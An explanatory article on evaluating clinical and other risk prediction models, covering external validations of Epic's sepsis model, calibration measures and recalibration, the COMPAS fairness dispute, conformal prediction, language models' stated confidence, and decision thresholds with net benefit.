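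Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the reference standard. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise, and when. Singh thought Epic had measured something that mattered little to hospitals or patients, though he did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

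Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1 and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. Two of the three come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so some hospitalizations were probably counted twice. The third covers nine hospitals in one network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of admissions, had the lowest AUROCs. The base rate itself does not affect the AUROC, but where sepsis is common, patients without it also tend to be very ill, which makes them harder to distinguish from patients with sepsis.

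In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked for leakage in the model's predictions for 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which checks for poor blood supply to the tissues) as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis.

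| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the last restriction, the PPV almost equaled the share of all patients who had sepsis, so an alert gave practically no information. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, "perhaps unintentionally". Version 1 did use antibiotics as a predictor.

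The test is somewhat harsh. Doctors order lactate tests for other reasons, so a lactate order does not prove that anyone suspected sepsis. The restriction also removes data, and any model has less data early in a stay. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria, so the early period is when a warning would have told doctors something new.

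Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested version 1 of the model on 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston, in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV 7.6%. When they counted sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, the PPV rose to 31.4%, but this figure also credits alerts that came after the sepsis had begun, which happened in half of the sepsis cases with an alert. Readers who see only the PPV cannot tell which time window was used.

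### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems that had each tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the health systems, they found the score threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

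| Health system | Sepsis | AUROC | Score for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which had a PPV of only 7% to 14% on the same patients at the same sensitivity. Even so, at least three in four patients flagged by version 2 never developed sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but only the third-highest PPV, because sepsis was rarest there.

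The fourth column shows the risk of copying another hospital's threshold. Michigan would find fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would raise more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. Local tuning increases this risk because the same score comes from a differently fitted model at each site. Testing a tuned model on new patients from the hospital whose earlier patients it was fitted to is also closer to a later-period test than to external validation, and the result is a poor guide to how the untuned model would perform.

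The 60% sensitivity also leaves some patients out. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because these early scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model could not have given a reliable warning for them, so it caught roughly 42% of all Michigan's sepsis cases in time.

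All four systems showed version 2's alerts to staff during the study. The alerts may have inflated the results by prompting staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, since sepsis rates did not change and the alerts merely replaced version 1's. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts.

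Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did run it silently, at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. They trained a local version on patients from early 2023 and used it to score 198,494 encounters in 2024. The AUROC was 0.89, and the PPV at 60% sensitivity was 20%, both similar to the results at the other four systems. This makes it less likely that visible alerts explain those systems' good results.

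Dutta and colleagues also tried three official definitions of sepsis on the same encounters. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. Two published studies may therefore report AUROCs this far apart only because they define sepsis differently.

The choice of patients matters just as much. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of these involved sepsis. Such patients are easy to rank below the seriously ill, which raises the AUROC. Among emergency patients who were admitted, the AUROC was only 0.75. The same effect may partly explain the high AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less.

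### Counting patients or counting predictions

Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week has several hundred. Most studies use only the patient's highest score and test whether it exceeded the threshold before sepsis began. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Tufts Medical Center, compares this method with one that judges each prediction separately. The data came from 31,951 hospitalizations in 2024, during which the untuned version 2 ran silently, and the alert threshold was 25.

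The patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The prediction-level analysis was hourly, starting two hours after admission, and tested whether the highest score of the past two hours predicted sepsis onset within the next eight.

| Analysis | AUROC | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
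|---|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Per prediction | 0.62 | about 4% | 24 |

Using a patient's highest score inflates the result. Suppose that a patient arrives on Monday morning and develops sepsis at six on Wednesday evening. The score is above 25 for 20 hours on Monday and Tuesday, falls, and rises above 25 again at noon on Wednesday. The patient-level analysis uses only the scores from ten on Wednesday morning, so it records one correct alert and leaves out the 20 hours of premature alarms. Nobody on the ward could have known on Monday that only Wednesday's scores would count. The prediction-level analysis counts the premature alarms as 20 errors, which is closer to what the nurses experienced.

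Length of stay adds to the problem, because a patient with more scores has more chances of a high one. The eight hours before sepsis can contain 32 scores, while the median patient without sepsis went home after 4.7 hours, with about 19. A typical patient without sepsis therefore had fewer chances of a false alarm, even though the analysis covered the whole stay.

The four-system study also analysed individual predictions and found much higher AUROCs, between 0.75 and 0.85, for sepsis within 12 hours. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. Their models were tuned and the Tufts model was not, which may explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the Tufts model's patient-level AUROC of 0.86 was well within the range of the tuned models.

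Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. At Tufts, both alerts and sepsis were concentrated in the first hours. Pooling all hours gives the model credit for scoring new arrivals higher than patients on their fifth day, but averaging by hour does not. Their 0.62 is therefore not directly comparable with the other prediction-level AUROCs.

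The PPVs agree much better than the AUROCs. Wong and colleagues found a per-prediction PPV of 3% to 5% for sepsis within 12 hours, close to the 4% at Tufts. Whichever AUROC one accepts, staff who responded to every score above the threshold would find imminent sepsis about once in 20 to 35 responses.

Hospitals usually reduce this burden by muting repeat alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which silences the alerts nearer to onset. Wong and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour rule and found far fewer alerts, but the PPV remained low. A hospital should therefore test the model together with its muting rule, because staff will encounter the two combined.

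Whether to count patients or predictions depends on how the alerts are used. Counting patients is reasonable if one alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, while counting predictions is reasonable if each alert interrupts a nurse and calls for action within hours. Neither PPV nor AUROC measures whether the alerts do more good than harm at a given threshold (their net benefit).

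### Lead time and what clinicians already suspected

Lead time is the interval between an alert and the event it predicts. It matters in sepsis because earlier treatment improves survival, and an alert can speed up treatment only if it arrives before doctors start it. In the first Michigan study, version 1 flagged only 183 patients (7% of those with sepsis) whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics. These patients were the most likely to have benefited from an alert.

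Version 2 does better on this count. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only predictions from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among patients whom the model correctly flagged, the median alert came 1.4 hours before the first such order at Emory and 7.1 hours before it at Michigan. (These medians leave out the 40% of cases that the model missed.)

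The results from Mass General Brigham are less clear. Excluding predictions made after culture or antibiotic orders had little or no effect, but excluding those made after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 on the definition used to train the model. Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. Lactate was also the most common first order in the study by Kamran and colleagues, so it may be the best available sign of early suspicion.

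Most studies measure lead time from the moment a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis, but doctors may have been worried for hours by then. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. Median lead times of 3.4 hours at Mass General Brigham and two hours at Tufts are less impressive by comparison. However, clinicians reading about a case in a sepsis survey are probably quicker to suspect sepsis than a doctor with 20 other patients, so seven hours may overstate how early they would act in practice.

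In all of these comparisons, a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a case, so any alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. The sensitivity figures therefore leave out the patients whom an alert could have helped most, and alerts for those patients may lower the PPV.

### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Two sets of guidelines cover studies of this kind. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. It requires them to state where and when the data came from, who was eligible, how they defined and measured the outcome and the predictors, and how they handled missing values. They should also justify the sample size, report accuracy with confidence intervals and describe any differences between groups of patients. Other items cover access to the data, code and model, which can be difficult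 when a company owns the model. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues both followed the checklist, so readers can find details such as the first-hour exclusion.

TRIPOD+AI covers reporting, so a badly designed study can comply with it fully. PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging the design. It has one set of questions for developing a model and another for evaluating it, both organised under participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Several questions concern leakage, including whether every predictor would be available when someone wants to use the model and whether the outcome's definition includes any of the predictors. A sepsis model that uses antibiotic orders to predict an outcome defined partly by antibiotic orders does badly on the second of these.

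Assessors judge risk of bias separately from applicability, which is how well a study's patients, predictors and outcome fit the question being asked. Patel and colleagues used the older version of PROBAST and found no significant risk of bias in any of the three studies of version 1, yet the AUROCs in those studies ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 at different hospitals. Even if each figure is trustworthy, a hospital considering the model won't know which to expect unless it runs the model silently on its own patients.

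## Whether stated probabilities can be believed

The studies of Epic's sepsis model mostly measured how well it ranked patients and how often its alerts were right. Many systems also state a probability, such as a 20% risk of a heart attack within ten years, and people act on the number itself. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. In symbols, with Y = 1 for a true case,

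P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p

for every probability p that the model states. Among all the patients with a stated risk of 20%, one in five should turn out to be cases.

A model can rank cases perfectly and still state the wrong probabilities. Suppose two of ten patients have a condition, and a model gives those two a 90% risk and the other eight a 60% risk. Its AUROC is 1 because every patient with the condition scores higher than every patient without it, yet the average stated risk is 66% when only 20% of the patients have the condition. A model that gives all ten patients a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between them.

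Poor calibration can matter more than a small difference in ranking. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2 (AUROC 0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated their risk. If doctors treated everyone with a stated risk above 20%, they would treat 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using NICE Framingham, compared with 110 using QRISK2, which was well calibrated.

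### Measures of calibration

The most informative check is a calibration plot, with the stated risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of true cases on the vertical axis. The curve of a calibrated model follows the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it for a precise curve. At a base rate of 3%, finding 200 patients with the condition requires a sample of almost 6,700.

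With less data, analysts can summarise the curve in two numbers. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Analysts fit the equation

logit P(Y = 1) = α + β × logit(p)

to patients with known outcomes. The calibration intercept α should be 0, and a negative value suggests that the model overestimates risk overall. (Analysts often estimate α with β fixed at 1, so that it measures only this overall error.) The calibration slope β should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones, which is typical of an overfitted model.

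Both numbers can be ideal even when the curve strays from the diagonal, because errors in different parts of the curve can cancel out. The slope alone is even weaker evidence of calibration, because a model that doubles everyone's odds still has a slope of exactly 1. Yet Stevens and Poppe (2018) found, in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, that 30 of 40 recent papers using the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

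Machine-learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort cases into bins by stated probability and, for each bin, find the gap between the average stated probability and the share of true cases. The ECE is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. For example, suppose a model gives a risk of 60% to 100 patients, of whom 80 have the condition, and a risk of 80% to another 100, of whom 60 have it. Its estimates are off by 20 percentage points in both groups. But a single bin from 50% to 100% gives an ECE of zero, because the average stated risk and the observed share of cases are both 70%. Splitting that bin at 70% gives an ECE of 0.20.

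Small bins cause the opposite error. If ten patients each have a true risk of 50%, often more or fewer than five will have the outcome, and the ECE counts any difference as miscalibration. With bins like this, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.12. *V-ECE* (2026) also notes that the usual estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the bias becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of cases.

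The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and the score needs no bins. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true belief. The ECE lacks this property, since a forecaster can get an ECE of zero by stating the base rate for everyone.

If analysts group cases with the same stated probability, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

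Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed share in each group, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed share and the overall base rate. Higher is better, because it means the model separates high-risk from low-risk patients. Uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the base rate, so it does not depend on the model.

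For example, a model gives 800 patients a 10% probability of being cases, and 80 of them are. It gives another 200 patients an 80% probability, and 120 of them are cases. The base rate is 20%.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.6)² | 0.008 |
| Resolution | 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)² | 0.040 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.160 |
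| Brier score | 0.008 − 0.040 + 0.160 | 0.128 |

Correcting the prediction from 80% to 60% would improve the score only from 0.128 to 0.120, although the error is large for those 200 patients. Brier scores are also hard to compare between populations with different base rates. At a base rate of 3%, a useless model that predicts 3% for everyone gets a seemingly excellent score of 0.029.

### Recalibration

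Developers can often correct the probabilities without retraining the model. They collect cases that were not used in training and whose outcomes are known, then fit a function that converts each stated probability into a more accurate one.

Logistic recalibration estimates an intercept α and a slope β, then replaces each stated probability p with the probability whose logit is α + β × logit(p). With few cases, it is safer to adjust only the intercept.

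Temperature scaling is common for neural networks, which compute a raw score for each possible answer and then convert the scores into probabilities. It divides all the raw scores by a single number, the temperature T. With two possible answers, this is logistic recalibration with α = 0 and β = 1/T. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a stated 90%, with odds of 9, becomes 75%, with odds of 3. A stated 50% stays at 50% at any temperature, so the method can make a model's probabilities less extreme but cannot correct a model whose risks are all too high.

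Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. Suppose four equally large groups, ordered from lowest to highest score, have observed rates of 10%, 30%, 20% and 60%. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns both 25%. Isotonic regression can correct any rising curve, but it needs more data than the other two methods because it may otherwise fit chance variation.

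None of these methods makes a model much better at distinguishing cases from non-cases. Logistic recalibration with a positive slope and temperature scaling with two classes leave the ranking of patients unchanged, and isotonic regression changes it only by adding ties. If a model gives cases and non-cases nearly the same scores, accurate recalibration will give almost every patient a probability near the base rate.

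### Correcting for a different base rate

A model built where a condition is common will tend to overestimate risk where it is rare. If the base rate is the only difference, a simple formula corrects the probabilities without any new outcomes:

new odds = stated odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate).

Suppose developers built a model where the base rate was 20%, and a clinic uses it where the base rate is 5%. These rates correspond to odds of 0.25 and about 0.053, so the clinic must multiply each patient's predicted odds by about 0.21. A predicted probability of 0.50 has odds of 1, which become 0.21, and the corrected probability is 0.21 / 1.21, or about 0.17.

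Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 1,000 patients at the original site, 200 are cases and 800 are not. Suppose 40 cases and 40 non-cases score 0.50, which is 20% of the cases and 5% of the non-cases. Among 1,000 patients at the clinic, 50 are cases and 950 are not. If the same percentages hold there, 10 cases and 47.5 non-cases will score 0.50, so the proportion of cases among patients with that score will be 10 / 57.5, or about 0.17.

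The correction therefore assumes that cases look the same at both sites, and that non-cases do too. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a coronary-disease model whose predictions this correction would have made worse. In the data used to build the model, 31% of patients had obstructed arteries, compared with 44% of the 4,888 patients on whom researchers tested it in Innsbruck, Austria. The formula would raise a stated 50% to about 64%. But the model was already overestimating risk in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Correcting for the intercept alone would lower a stated 50% to about 26%.

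A hospital with its own outcome data can avoid the assumption by estimating the error directly. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* did this at two Kenyan hospitals by re-estimating the model's intercept from the observed frequency of the outcome.

### Calibration within groups and the COMPAS dispute

A model can be calibrated overall while it overestimates risk for one group and underestimates it for another. Calibration within groups requires P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p in each group. Without it, a judge has reason to treat two defendants with the same score differently according to their group.

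The best-known dispute over group fairness concerns COMPAS, a tool that Northpointe sold to US courts. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years. The news organisation counted any score above 4 as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
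|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged (false-positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders not flagged (false-negative rate) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their White counterparts to be flagged as higher risk. Northpointe rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the scores were equally predictive for both races and that the difference in errors follows naturally when an unbiased scoring rule is applied to groups with different distributions of scores. In its reply, ProPublica accepted that Black defendants' higher rearrest rate would lead to more of them being flagged, but said this was only part of the story. A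 judge cares whether a flag means the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged.

The two sides were mostly dividing the same counts by different totals. COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants who did not reoffend. They were 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of the Black defendants who were flagged. For White defendants, the corresponding figures are 23% and 41%. In its reply, ProPublica mistakenly described the 45% as a share of the flagged defendants.

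Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two kinds of equality conflict. With b for the base rate,

false-positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity.

If PPV and sensitivity are both 60% in two groups with base rates of 51% and 39%, the false-positive rates must be about 42% and 26%. A developer who equalises the false-positive rates has to let PPV or sensitivity differ between the groups.

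*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a threshold. Its three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same for non-cases. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

The proof starts from calibration, which makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, b. If x is the average score for true cases and y the average for non-cases, then b = b × x + (1 − b) × y, which rearranges to b / (1 − b) = y / (1 − x). Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same b, unless x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. The theorem also applies to a judge's own probability estimates.

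*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that a model can be calibrated in each group and also have the same AUROC in each. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS ranked risk about as well among Black defendants as among White defendants. Its high-risk scores were less comparable between the sexes, since 61% of men who received one reoffended, compared with 48% of women.

Neither result establishes that COMPAS was fair. Chouldechova notes that the effect of unequal false-positive rates depends on how the score is used. If a high score brings a harsher penalty, people who would not have reoffended are more likely to receive that penalty in one group than in the other. If it brings help, such as a treatment programme, the same inequality may benefit them. The outcome is also a proxy label, because the data record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more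 readily for the same conduct, the base rates are distorted, and a score calibrated to arrests may not be calibrated to offending.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied the two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. The mistake affects the PPVs but should not affect the false-positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

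### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one probability, and guarantees that the set contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

A hospital might run a finished model on 99 past patients with known diagnoses. For each patient, it records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a higher value means a larger error. It then takes the 90th smallest value, which might be 0.85. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%. If the model gives 60% to a heart attack, 25% to a blood clot in the lung and 10% to acid reflux, the doctor sees the first two. In general, with n past patients and an allowed error rate of α, the hospital takes the kth smallest value, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

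The set is guaranteed to contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α if the past patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as with random draws from one population. The new patient's value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model need not be calibrated or even good, but a bad model will produce sets too large to be useful.

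Exchangeability fails under distribution shift, for example if the past patients came in summer and the new ones come during a flu epidemic. The 90% is also an average over possible samples of past patients, so with only 99 of them, the true rate for later patients could easily be 85% or 95%.

Coverage can also be much lower in a subgroup than it is on average. If 900 of 1,000 patients belong to a group with 95% coverage and the other 100 to a group with 45%, the overall coverage is 90%. The hospital can run the procedure separately in each group, which gives each its own guarantee, but it must choose the groups in advance and have enough past patients in each. No version of the procedure can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual patient without further assumptions.

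### Language models' stated confidence

Users can ask a language model to state its confidence as a number, which is at least easier to check than a word such as "likely". Here Y = 1 means the answer is correct. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100 after each answer.

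| Model | Correct | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

These errors are fairly small, and part of each is noise, because the researchers calculated the ECE separately for each specialty's 100 questions. On 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that was 90% sure of every answer would have an average ECE of about 0.02. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, so accuracy is not a reliable guide to which model's confidence to trust.

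Exam questions probably make language models' stated probabilities look more reliable than harder questions would, because the models get most exam questions right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy sets, such as science trivia, and overconfident on hard ones, such as logic problems from the US law-school admission test. People show the same pattern, and one explanation is that confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. The models also guessed people's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, and stated the chance that each guess was close. In the hardest version of this task, they stated a 34% chance on average,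 when the true chance, according to life tables, was 10%.

Measurements on harder expert tasks fit this pattern. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, two models read 36 heart tracings five times each. Gemini 3 Pro's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. ChatGPT 5.2's averages were lower, at 75.1% and 72.7%, but its confidence was hardly more informative. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.400 and 0.230 respectively. Since 24 of the 36 patients had a blocked artery, someone who ignored the tracings and stated a 67% chance of a blockage every time would have scored 0.222, better than either model.

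In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) went well beyond exam questions and asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After the researchers removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The average stated chance was 62%, but the model resolved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), whereas stating 10% for every problem would have scored 0.093. The selection made overconfidence more likely, because a model that picks problems by its own estimates will tend to pick those it has overestimated, but a gap of 52 percentage points is still very large.

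Newer models can also be overconfident on less extreme tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined answers from models that gather evidence before responding. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all of its answers with 90% to 100% confidence. In the easier condition, its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% were correct.

Recalibration could help only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. They did in the study of conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714, although nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The model resolved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably start with those 17 problems while ignoring the stated probabilities. In the study of heart tracings, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much less well. *Just how sure are you?*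 (2026) reports a similar limit on questions about medical images. Where models were right only about 20% of the time, none of the tested methods for eliciting confidence adequately separated right answers from wrong ones.

Rewording the prompt is not a reliable fix either. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested several prompts on small models answering questions about medical images, and none consistently improved calibration. Asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agreed worked better than asking for a probability, but it required more computation.

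A correction fitted to one kind of question may also fail on another. In Boie and colleagues' study, the average expected calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. If a hospital fitted one correction to all specialties together, its doctors would probably still get overconfident advice on social and preventive medicine.

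## Choosing alert thresholds and sending cases to a human

Deciding what to do requires a threshold for acting as well as a well-calibrated probability. The threshold should depend on how much worse it is to miss a true case than to raise a false alarm, so it can differ between actions. A 12% risk of sepsis may justify a blood test but not a bed in intensive care.

Let p be the probability that a patient has the condition, C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN, because it does harm only if the patient has the condition. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Acting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which rearranges to

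p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, p_t. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, p_t is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If it is nine times as bad, p_t is 10%. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to a life. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that this ratio is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. The formula can also be used in reverse. Doctors who act once the risk reaches 10% are implicitly treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

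C_FN covers only the harm that acting would have prevented. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. For a patient with a 10% risk, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so p_t is 10%. A drug that cut the risk by a fifth would lower p_t to 5%, even if the disease and the model stayed the same.

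A rule that weighs missed cases against false alarms works only with a true probability. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, as Tuttle and colleagues point out, so an alert threshold of 25 does not mean a 25% risk. A hospital can apply the rule to the score only after checking what share of its patients with scores near 25 develop sepsis.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, applies the same reasoning to a whole system. It counts the true alerts and subtracts the false ones at the exchange rate that p_t implies. With TP true alerts and FP false alerts among n patients, the net benefit is

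NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t / (1 − p_t).

At a p_t of 10%, the last factor is 1/9, so nine false alarms offset one true alert. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven true cases per 100 patients with no false alarms.

In the silent run of Epic's model at Tufts, sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospitalizations, and a score threshold of 25 gave a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Per 1,000 hospitalizations, that is 33 × 0.62 = 20.5 true alerts and 967 × 0.124 = 119.9 false ones. At a p_t of 10%, nine false alerts cancel one true alert, so NB = 0.0205 − 0.1199 / 9, or about 0.007. At a p_t of 20%, four false alerts cancel one true alert, so NB = 0.0205 − 0.1199 / 4, or about −0.010. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 hospitalizations for the alert, for treating everyone and for treating no one.

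| p_t | How many times worse a miss is | Follow the alert | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 19.2 | 23.2 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 14.1 | −17.9 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 7.1 | −74.4 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −9.5 | −208.8 | 0 |

The alert's net benefit is zero where p_t equals the PPV, about 14.5%, because the benefit of the true alerts then equals the harm of the false ones. Treating everyone has a higher net benefit than the alert only if p_t is below 1.5%, the risk among patients without an alert. The alert is therefore useful for actions that doctors would take at a risk between 1.5% and 14.5%. It might justify taking a patient's blood pressure again, but not giving a drug that doctors would give only at a risk above 20%.

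This range is probably too wide, because it uses the patient-level analysis, which Tuttle and colleagues warn does not correspond to any single decision. With the per-prediction PPV, the upper limit would fall from 14.5% to about 4%. But the table keeps the score threshold at 25. A hospital with a p_t of 20% could raise the score threshold so that the alert flagged fewer but sicker patients, which might make the net benefit positive again.

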